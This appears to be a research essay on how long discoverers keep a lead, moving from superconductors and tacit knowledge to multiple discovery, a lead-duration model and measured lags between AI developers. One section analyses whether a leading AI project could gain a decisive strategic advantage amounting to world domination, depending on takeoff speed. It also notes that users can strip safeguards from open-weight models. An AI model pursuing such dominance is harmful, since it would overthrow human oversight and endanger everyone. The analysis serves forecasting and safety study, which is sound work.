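Later that year, *Achieving superconductivity in infinite-layer nickelate thin films by aluminum sputtering deposition* (2024) described an easier method, which coats the film with aluminium to draw out the oxygen. It also noted that different groups had struggled to reproduce results with calcium hydride. Such improvements can make a hard recipe easy without the discoverer revealing anything.

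### Tacit knowledge

Some of what the nickelate groups lacked was probably tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down and passes mainly through practice or personal contact. The best-known study of it, Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. The main difficulty is that an electrical discharge in gas at that pressure tends to collapse into an arc.

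A Canadian defence laboratory first operated a TEA laser, a type of carbon dioxide laser, early in 1968, kept it secret for two years and announced it in January 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler type of TEA laser could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He later visited five laboratories in North America.

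Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded learned how through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had a working laser. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. In a later interview (Fetz and Collins), he called this "a very clean result".

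Scientists deliberately withheld some of the missing information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

But full openness would not have solved the problem, because the builders did not know which details mattered. One laser worked only because of the inductance of its transformer, which people had thought unimportant. A British laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that the electrodes had to be very precise, and found them impossible to make. Yet another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

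Collins admits that he chose a case that suited his argument. The field was new, so few scientists had learned the relevant skills in their training. That may be the main difference from the cuprates, because many chemists and physicists in 1986 already had the know-how to make a good ceramic. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues write that most groups working on oxide films are made up of physicists with little experience of the chemistry that nickelates require. The Singapore group avoided part of this problem by doing the second step in its deposition chamber, which is equipment that such groups know well.

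Tacit knowledge can delay copying for years. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses energy. Western scientists first repeated them successfully in 1999, about twenty years later. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge.

It offers less protection against rivals already working on the same problem. Collins notes that a British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version of the TEA laser, though they had apparently not thought of the simpler version.

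### Verifying, and the claims that failed

A real superconductor that works above 77 K is easy to recognise. The students in Gilroy needed only liquid nitrogen and a strong magnet for the test. False claims take longer to disprove, because a failed attempt to repeat the result can mean either that the claim is wrong or that the sample is bad.

From March 1987 many laboratories reported signs of superconductivity above 200 K. Some signs never appeared again, some were reproducible but had a different cause, and some were too faint to follow up. By April 1988 none had led to a new superconductor at even 90 K. In the same period, several laboratories confirmed each of the bismuth and thallium discoveries within days of its announcement. Because a laboratory could bake such oxides overnight, a year without confirmation was strong evidence against a claim.

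LK-99, the supposed room-temperature superconductor that a Korean group announced on 22 July 2023, was also quick to test because its ingredients were common and a school kiln could reach the 925 °C needed for the final baking. Nine days later, Kumar, Karn and Awana (2023), in *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99*, reported from New Delhi that they had followed the published heat treatment and found no sign of bulk superconductivity. In August, *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99* (2023) noted that no experiment had yet reproduced the claim.

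These failures were not conclusive by themselves, because groups had also repeatedly failed to make nickelate films even though the Stanford result was real. An explanation of the original measurements and a better sample settled the matter for LK-99 in about five weeks. Several groups traced the drop in resistance to a copper sulfide impurity. *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9&lt;x&lt;1.1) containing Cu2S* reported that the sulfide's resistance changed at temperatures 13 K apart on cooling and on warming, which is typical of a change in crystal structure. In *Single crystal synthesis, structure, and magnetism of Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O*, Puphal, Akbar and colleagues (2023) grew crystals without the impurity. The crystals were transparent and highly insulating, and showed no magnetic transition between 2 and 800 K.

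Chu's group in Houston thought most of these early experiments had been hasty, and published a slower study in November. The group reached the same conclusion and found further problems with the original evidence. In the Korean group's video, one end of the sample never left the magnet, and the reported magnetic response was stronger than that of a perfect superconductor, which is physically impossible.

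Claims can survive for longer when testing them requires special equipment. In 2020 *Nature* published a report of superconductivity at 288 K in a compound of carbon, sulfur and hydrogen, at about 2.6 million atmospheres. Far fewer groups could test that claim than could make LK-99. The journal retracted the report two years later.

### Why the famous cases are fast

The table lists the cases with dates clear enough to compare. Each lag runs from when the discoverers made the result public to the first known match by another group.

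| Result | Made public | Matched elsewhere | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thallium oxide, 106 K | 22 February 1988 | 23 February 1988 | one day |
| Iron arsenide, 26 K | 23 February 2008 | by early March 2008 | one to two weeks |
| Magnesium diboride, 39 K | 10 January 2001 | by 31 January 2001 | up to three weeks |
| First cuprate | September 1986 | November 1986 | two months |
| Nickelate films | August 2019 | by April 2020 | up to eight months |
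| Sapphire measurement | about 1979 | summer 1999 | about twenty years |

The cases on this list are famous ones, not a random sample, so their average would make copying look faster than it usually is. The cuprates became famous partly because so many laboratories could make them. If each sample had needed months of delicate work, few groups would have had anything to report in New York in March 1987. Discoveries that nobody manages to repeat tend to be forgotten or recorded as mistakes, though a few of them may have been real.

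Studies of tacit knowledge have the opposite bias, because sociologists interested in it will look for techniques that are hard to pass on. Nowotny and Felt also warn that it is difficult to tell a unique event from a lasting pattern. A fairer estimate would start from every new superconductor announced in a given period, famous or not, and record how long a second laboratory took to reproduce each one, or that none did.

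The famous cases may still be the right comparison for a discovery that promises large profits or a military advantage. Such a discovery will also attract many capable groups, so the average for all discoveries would overstate the discoverer's lead. The nickelates are the main reason for caution, because only five groups could make them after two and a half years, even though they had attracted hundreds of papers.

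## How often separate groups find the same thing, and how long a lead lasts

In 1987 and 2008 most rivals started from someone else's recipe, or at least a hint. But a discoverer who reveals nothing can still lose the lead if another group finds the same thing independently. Bellcore nearly discovered YBCO independently, having made the right mixture before Wu did.

Sociologists call it a multiple discovery when separate people or groups find the same thing independently. For example, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions that two or more people made independently at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any one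 inventor.

The sociologist Robert Merton went further, proposing in a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science* that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so the discoveries that need special explanation are those made only once. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose results became known only after others had found them again. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton explained that scientists working far apart draw on the same knowledge and tools, and that the same needs direct their attention to the same problems.

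This claim is hard to test because once a result is published, other groups that were close to it give up or turn to replicating it. So even when only one group is known to have made a discovery, another may have been close to making it.

### How many ideas have more than one discoverer

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price and the psychologist Dean Simonton showed that chance alone could produce many multiples. Suppose that a thousand researchers each pick at random one of a thousand ideas that are ready to be found. There is one researcher per idea on average, but some ideas will attract several and others none. If the average is μ, the Poisson distribution gives the share of ideas with exactly k discoverers:

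P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

With μ = 1, about 37% of the ideas have no discoverer, 37% have one, 18% have two and 8% have more. So 58% of the ideas that anyone finds have a single discoverer. Multiples are common in this model, but no discovery is inevitable, because researchers miss more than a third of the ideas within their reach.

Measured rates are much lower than the other 42%. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that lists like Ogburn and Thomas's prove only that multiples happen, because nobody compiled a matching list of discoveries made once. Clancy reviews several attempts to do better:

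- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, about 2.5% of projects would end that way.
- Structural biologists deposit each new protein structure in a shared database before publication, which leaves a record of work that rivals could not yet see. Two or more teams were working separately on 2.9% of the proteins.
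- The US patent office decided 1,329 contests over who had invented something first between 1998 and 2014, or about 0.02% of the patents it granted from a similar period. The fight over YBCO was a contest of this kind.

The protein figure would fit the Poisson model only if μ were about 0.06, which would mean biologists miss 94% of the ideas within their reach. More likely, an average over all ideas is misleading, because the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that duplication is fairly common when everyone can see in advance that an idea will matter, and rare otherwise. On this view, the first cuprate had few potential discoverers because hardly anyone was looking for superconductivity in oxides, but by January 1987 there were many potential discoverers of a superconductor above 77 K.

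The difference becomes large over time. Clancy calculates that if the chance of somebody else finding an idea is 2 to 3% a year, the chance that nobody else finds it in twenty years is 54 to 67%. At 10% a year, that chance is only 12%.

*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) tested the Poisson model on four collections of multiples, including Merton's 264 cases and Simonton's 1,434. The model fitted none of them. Each had a long tail, in which a few discoveries had many more discoverers than the model predicts. This could happen because some ideas attract far more people than others, or because the discoverers influenced one another. Li and colleagues take the long tail to mean that multiples are not independent, but they still agree with Merton that discoveries come from historical conditions more than from isolated genius.

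### The same discovery, and shared causes

Any count of multiples depends on what qualifies as the same discovery. According to *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026), critics object that some cases fit the label much more easily than others. The 2.9% figure for proteins includes closely related proteins as well as identical ones. Li and colleagues group papers together if later work cited them in place of the same earlier paper, but papers grouped this way can give quite different answers. Even the three groups that found superconductivity in LiFeAs within two weeks disagreed about its composition and structure.

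The other objection is that discoverers who never spoke to each other may still share a source. Li and colleagues count Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper and James Watson and Francis Crick's as independent proposals of DNA's double helix, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data. In superconductivity, four laboratories tried strontium in December 1986 because all had the Zurich recipe.

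The First World War gives some idea of how much shared sources matter. Scientists on each side largely lost access to the other's journals, and the share of their citations going to enemy papers fell by 85%. A study that Clancy describes found that the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike every year until the war ended. If discoveries depended only on the state of knowledge in 1914, the two sides should have kept duplicating each other's work. Titles are a crude measure, though, and the war also changed what each side wanted to study.

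Shared sources also make recent counts hard to interpret. *More of the same?* (2026) compared papers from each year with papers from the previous five years. For 2025 it found 139 pairs that expressed the same idea, more than five times the yearly average for 2015 to 2020. But the later authors could have read the earlier paper, and some pairs may come from copying, since the study searched for similar passages of text. Even papers that appear close together may not be independent, because preprints spread ideas through AI research within months, as Huang (2026) notes in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*.

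### A formula for the lead

A simple model shows how quickly additional rivals shorten a lead. Suppose n groups work separately towards the same result, and each succeeds at a constant rate r per month. When r is small, it is roughly the chance that a group succeeds in any given month.

Once the first group has the result, n − 1 groups are left. Their rates add up, so in a very short time t the chance that one of them succeeds is (n − 1)rt, and the chance that none does is 1 − (n − 1)rt. Multiplying these chances of failure together over D months gives

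chance that the lead lasts at least D months = exp(−(n − 1)rD)

and the average lead is 1/((n − 1)r) months.

If r = 0.05, for example, a group working alone would need 20 months on average. With ten groups, the nine rivals have a combined rate of 0.45 a month, so the average lead is 2.2 months and the chance of a lead of at least six months is exp(−2.7), or about 7%. With three groups, the average lead is 10 months and the chance of a lead that long is 55%.

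Suppose the discoverer announces the result without the recipe, and this hint multiplies each rival's rate by ten. The table shows what happens if the announcement comes immediately, after three months or never.

| Announcement | Average lead, ten groups | Chance of six months, ten groups | Average lead, three groups | Chance of six months, three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 months | 7% | 10 months | 55% |
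| After three months | 1.7 months | practically zero | 3.3 months | 4% |
| At once | 7 days | practically zero | 1 month | 0.2% |

When ten groups are competing, a group that waits three months to announce gets most of the lead it would have if it never announced, because a rival will probably have succeeded by then. When only three are competing, announcing at three months shortens the lead much more.

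The factor of ten is an assumption, and there is little historical evidence for choosing the numbers. The first rival report of a 90 K superconductor came 23 days after Wu's call. If that was a single draw from the distribution above, a 95% confidence interval for the average lead runs from about six days to two and a half years. This interval also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful because Houston's announcement came during those 23 days.

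### Where the assumptions fail

Nobody knows r in advance, and this makes long leads more likely than the formula predicts. Suppose half of all discoveries are easy, with r = 0.09, and half are hard, with r = 0.01. The average rate is still 0.05, but the chance that one of ten groups keeps a six-month lead rises from 7% to about 30%. Nearly all the long leads come from the hard discoveries.

Some groups are also faster than others. Merton thought that a scientific genius does the work of many other scientists. If such a person makes the discovery first, the lead is longer because the remaining groups are slower than average, but the lead is likely to be short if the genius is among the rivals.

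The number of groups is just as uncertain. Merton noted that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the problem without solving it. Counting only the successful groups makes n too small and r too large. An announcement can raise n, as it did in early 1987, when physicists dropped their other work to join the search.

The formula treats the groups as independent, but rivals read the same papers. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) models this by letting each searcher follow a common clue with probability c and a private clue otherwise. All those who follow the common clue count as one searcher, because they succeed or fail together. With N searchers, the average number of independent ones is

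N(1 − c) + 1 − (1 − c)^N

If ten groups each have an 80% chance of following the same clue, they are equivalent to only about three groups searching independently. Several groups may make the discovery within days of each other if the clue is right, but a discoverer who ignored it may keep the lead for a long time if it is wrong.

A constant rate also ignores the progress a group makes, so one that has worked for a year counts as no closer to success than one that started yesterday. Genfu Chen's group repeated Hosono's result in a week because it already had the undoped compound. Experiments also take a minimum time, however good the hint. Most groups could not make nickelate films even with a complete recipe, so an announcement about nickelates would multiply r by much less than ten.

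### A 140-year jump and a three-week lead

A discoverer who leaps far ahead of the previous record might be harder to catch. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has collected historical data on such leaps and measures each one by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it was worth. Its *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020) puts the first cuprate 26 years ahead of the trend and YBCO 140 years ahead. The record had been rising by 0.41 K a year, so YBCO's gain of nearly 60 K would have taken well over a century.

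Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looked at 37 technological trends and found only ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. YBCO is one of them, along with nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph. These figures depend on judgement. For example, the steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes had been growing steadily, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth had already been accelerating. Grace is inclined to see YBCO more as the start of a faster trend, in which the record superconducting temperature rose by 5.7 K a year, than as a single leap.

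The size of these jumps does not predict how long the lead lasted. The first cuprate was the smaller jump, but nobody outside IBM matched it for about ten months, while YBCO's discoverers kept their lead for about three weeks. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. The Great Eastern apparently remained the largest ship ever built for about forty years, but it lost money and nobody had much reason to copy it.

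AI Impacts measures how far a result exceeds past records, but the length of a lead depends on how close rivals are to the same result. In January 1987 the rival groups had the Zurich recipe, knew that pressure raised the critical temperature, and were only one substitution away from YBCO. Grace describes a similar case in aviation. Aeroplanes had been improving for years before any could cross the Atlantic nonstop, so the first to do it, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. But several other teams were preparing to make the same flight.

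### Lags between projects and decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build an AI much more capable than humans could gain a "decisive strategic advantage" from its lead. A comment on *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), part of an online reading group on the book, gives his definition of the term as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination".

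Bostrom's answer depends on how the lag between projects compares with the length of the takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. In the twentieth-century races he looked at, such as those for the atomic bomb and the first satellite, the second project was usually a few months to a few years behind. *Superintelligence 6*, another guide from the reading group, summarises his three cases. In a fast takeoff, lasting minutes to days, the first project would probably finish before the next one began. In a slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries, several projects would advance together. In a moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, either could happen.

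The formula for the lead gives exp(−(n − 1)rT) as the chance that the first project completes a takeoff of T months before any rival starts. With ten groups and r = 0.05, the chance is 90% for a one-week takeoff and 0.5% for a one-year takeoff. With three groups, the chances are 98% and 30%. If rivals learn at the start that the transition is possible, and this multiplies their rates by ten, the chance for ten groups and a one-week takeoff falls from 90% to about 35%.

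In the same online discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised the rest of the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale expects systems like today's language models to take months or years to become strongly superintelligent, and so thinks several projects might reach that point together. Pimpale adds that the leader's advantage may spread as its secrets leak.

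Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a slower takeoff might be enough for such an advantage. Kokotajlo estimated that a great power of the industrial era could have taken over the world with a 30-year lead over the others. If AI made progress 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be enough, and if it made progress 100 times faster, about four months would be. Kokotajlo later added a note that the argument contained a big mistake. One difficulty is that faster progress could also help the followers. If progress is 10 times faster and r also rises tenfold, a three-year lead becomes as unlikely as a 30-year lead was before.

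The value of a lead also depends on how fast the leader improves while it lasts. At 5.7 K a year, three weeks of progress in superconductors came to about a third of a kelvin. Owning a sample of YBCO did not help anyone find the next material, but a capable AI might help build its successor. The average lead in the ten-group example was 2.2 months. If the leader's capability doubled every six months, that lead would leave it about 1.3 times as capable as its nearest rival. If its capability doubled every week, it would be roughly 800 times as capable.

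## How long AI developers take to match one another

The lags between rival AI developers are only partly documented. The leading American developers now match one another within weeks, while developers with much less computing power usually need several months to catch up. In 2020 even a strong laboratory could take almost two years to match a rival.

### GPT-3 and the models that matched it

OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its abilities came mostly from its size. OpenAI kept the trained parameters, or weights, private and sold access to the model's answers. Rivals could read much of the method in the paper but had to work out how to train such a large model on many chips at once.

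DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. It did not publish Gopher until December 2021, so outsiders would have put the lag at 19 months. Meta was the first to set out to copy GPT-3 and succeed, releasing OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's paper. Even then, Meta may not have fully matched GPT-3. OPT's accuracy on 14 benchmarks was only about 2% lower, but it later became clear that OPT was probably much weaker.

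Most developers that reached GPT-3's level in those two years did so through their own research on similar models. DeepMind had started to build larger language models before GPT-3 appeared, so Gopher was partly an independent discovery. GPT-3 sped up such work at DeepMind and Google, perhaps by six months, though anything from one to 18 months is plausible.

The main obstacle was computing power. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and the final run probably cost around $12 million. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 with computing time that a cloud company donated. Its best model took about a sixth as much computation to train and was much weaker. By the time Meta trained OPT, newer chips had cut the cost of the final run to roughly $2 million, and Nvidia had published free software for training models of this size.

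### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. OpenAI said it had trained them to do this by trial and error, but did not publish the detailed method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days later.

The response to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is a good example of rediscovery from a hint. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that several developers followed o1 within months. It compares such cases to the four-minute mile, because once one developer has made a breakthrough, others know it is possible and try harder. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within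 seven months of its release, also from limited public information.

The lag of 130 days depends on the version of o1 used for comparison. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, o1-mini scores about 137 and the full o1, released on 17 December 2024, scores about 143. R1 scored about 139, between the two. DeepSeek's revised R1 of May 2025 reached about 142, which is close enough to count as a match. Measured from the release of the full o1, the lag was therefore a little over five months.

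R1 also needed less computation than o1. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1 and, much more speculatively, ten times as many for o1. It adds that many claims about R1's low cost are exaggerated.

### Turning scores into months

The index borrows a method from educational testing, where a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. For AI models,

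expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability at which a model scores 50%), and s measures how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI fits all three to the published results. It sets the scale so that GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

Under the formula, two models that differ in capability get almost the same score when a benchmark is too easy for them. Suppose that s is 0.1 and that one model is eight points more capable than the other. If the better model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the two will score 50% and 31%. If the better model is 40 points above the benchmark's difficulty, they will score 98% and 96%.

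Since September 2024, the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, so one point corresponds to roughly 26 days of progress.

### Open-weight models behind closed ones

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best models of any kind, including closed models available only through their developers. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months in an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025.

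This rule is lenient. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and an open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher, the lag is six months. The gap in score was eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, that is about seven months of progress, with a range of six to nine. The estimated lag therefore ranges from four to seven months, depending on what counts as a match.

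Narrower tests give similar results. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings up to October 2026, open models were about seven months behind closed models at interpreting photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and six to seven months behind at hacking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On that index, the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months, although the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was by then well ahead of both.

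### Chinese models behind American ones

Epoch AI made a similar day-by-day comparison, treating scores within one point as equal. It found that the best Chinese model was on average seven months behind the best American one from 2023 to the end of 2025. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, released in March 2023.

In May 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, the part of programming that produces what users see.

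The analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, measured K3 on both indexes. K3 was less than two months behind on Artificial Analysis's index. On Epoch AI's, its preliminary score of 155.5 fell between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The 90% interval for that score, 153.9 to 158.2, runs roughly from GPT-5.2's level to GPT-5.5's, so the lag could be anywhere from three to seven months.

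| Comparison | Measure and sample | Lag in months | Error or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open behind closed | Epoch AI's index, daily, January to May 2026 | 4 | 6 under a stricter rule |
| Open behind closed | Artificial Analysis's index, GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 | one model |
| Chinese behind US | Epoch AI's index, daily, 2023 to 2025 | 7 | 4 to 14 |
| Chinese behind US | CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 | one model |
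| Chinese behind US | Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 | about 3 to 7 |
| Chinese behind US | Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 2.9 from fitted trends |

These six pieces of evidence overlap. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so comparing Chinese with American models mostly involves the same models as comparing open with closed ones.

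Some commentators thought K3 had closed the gap. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in a report, "China has caught up in frontier AI," that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger thezvi disagreed in *On Kimi K3*, estimating that K3 was at least four months behind, with a best guess of six.

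Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of index. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index, which scaling01 regards as a measure of everyday usefulness. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. K3 may well have been nearly as useful as the best American models for ordinary programming but months behind them on the hardest problems.

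Gaps in percent are less informative than gaps in time. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3%. A small percentage can represent many months. GPT-5.5 scores only 5% higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, but OpenAI released it more than eight months later.

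### Why the real gap may be larger or smaller

Developers can raise a model's scores on well-known tests by tuning it to them. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions are private, which suggests that their developers tune more heavily to the public ones. Moonshot chose the 35 benchmarks on which it reported K3's results. Of these, 24 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested long documents or hacking. When the British and American governments' testers tried K3 on hacking tasks, it performed "significantly below" the leading models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

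Unreleased models also make the measured gap too small. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and the public could not use it even then. Epoch AI's index leaves out models without enough public results, but scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would have scored about 161, more than five points above K3. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, but scaling01 thinks American developers spend longer on safety tests, which could add another month to the true gap.

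The lag also depends on when it is measured. K3 was about five months behind on the day it came out, with the lag growing by a day each day until the next Chinese release. If major releases come every six months, the average lag is about three months longer than the lag on release day. An estimate made just after an impressive launch will therefore probably understate the lag for the rest of the year.

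Other errors make followers look further behind than they are. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the models' scores. An average over many abilities can also hide one in which the follower has already caught up, as K3 had in front-end coding.

All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the level of a follower's current model, but a developer that has just built something dangerous needs to know how long rivals will take to match it. By extending the trends, scaling01 expects a Chinese model to reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. This is about twice the lag measured for K3, because Mythos Preview was well above the trend and Chinese scores have been rising more slowly than American ones. It is only a forecast, and faster progress at a single Chinese company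 could bring the date forward to late 2026.

### Weeks between the leaders

The lags among the leading American developers are much shorter. The table lists some of their releases between November 2025 and March 2026, with scores from Epoch AI.

| Released | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.5 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
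| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 155.3 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 156.6 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |

First place went from Google DeepMind to OpenAI, back to Google DeepMind and then to OpenAI again in less than four months. On 5 February, OpenAI and Anthropic released models of nearly equal strength on the same day. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the exact order means little, but the three companies were clearly close.

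Almost none of these models can have been a response to the one before it. A large training run takes about three months, so a developer that matches a rival's new model in two weeks must have almost finished its own when the rival's came out. The developers were not fully independent, because they had read the same research and hired from the same pool of people. But if one had kept its model secret, the others would probably have reached the same level at about the same time.

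In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced, two days apart, that their models had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The exam's fixed date partly explains why the announcements came so close together. If one developer had reached that level in March and the other in June, both would still have shown it in July.

### How a capability spreads

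Reading papers is the easiest way for AI developers to match one another. The GPT-3 paper showed other developers that a much larger model was worth building, and DeepSeek published R1's weights and an account of its training. Papers also help the leaders, because large companies read small companies' research.

Researchers who change employers bring tacit knowledge that papers leave out. Several of Anthropic's founders had built GPT-3 at OpenAI, so they did not have to rediscover how to train such a model. Researchers have also moved from OpenAI to smaller developers such as Mistral AI in France, but others move the other way, and the richest companies pay more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

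A rival can also use distillation, which means training its own model on a large number of answers from a stronger one. It doesn't need access to the stronger model's weights, and often needs only an ordinary customer account. About four billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to pass on much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from them.

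DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's answers, using versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. On a test of graduate-level science, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 62% and the version with 1.5 billion scored 34%, compared with 72% for R1. The gap looks much smaller on an easier mathematics test, where the same two versions scored 94% and 84% and R1 scored 97%.

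Distillation has other limits. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually also needs large-scale practice by trial and error, which the developer has to pay for. A company can also restrict its best model to selected customers so that rivals cannot distil it. Other defences seem to be working. In November 2026 The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter, that Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, was late with its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. If this is accurate, distillation had been saving Z.AI a significant amount of time.

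A capability spreads fastest when a developer releases a model's weights, because others then need only download the model and find hardware to run it. Users can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. Theft of a closed model's weights would have a similar effect for the thief. Such thefts are hard to count because thieves want to stay hidden and victims may prefer not to publicise them.

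A capability can also spread without a leak because it becomes cheaper to build or run. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year.

### The barrier that ceramics lacked

The students in Gilroy made YBCO with cheap powders and the school's kiln, but nobody can train a leading AI model with such modest resources. By Epoch AI's estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023, nearly 70 times as many as GPT-3, and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took perhaps 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 6 × 10²⁴.

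The final training run is only part of the expense, since AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, and OpenAI outspent them by even more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release. The leading developers will soon have data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each.

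In superconductivity, a rival with the recipe could often repeat a discovery in days. An AI developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need months for a new training run, and the leader would keep improving during that time. The expense of training also limits the number of competitors, which lengthens the average lead.

### Can efficiency replace computing power?

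The essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* asks whether a follower with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can compete by using it more efficiently. It considers three ways: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and distilling their models. A method helps the follower catch up only if it helps the follower more than the leaders. If they all become three times as efficient, the tenfold gap remains.

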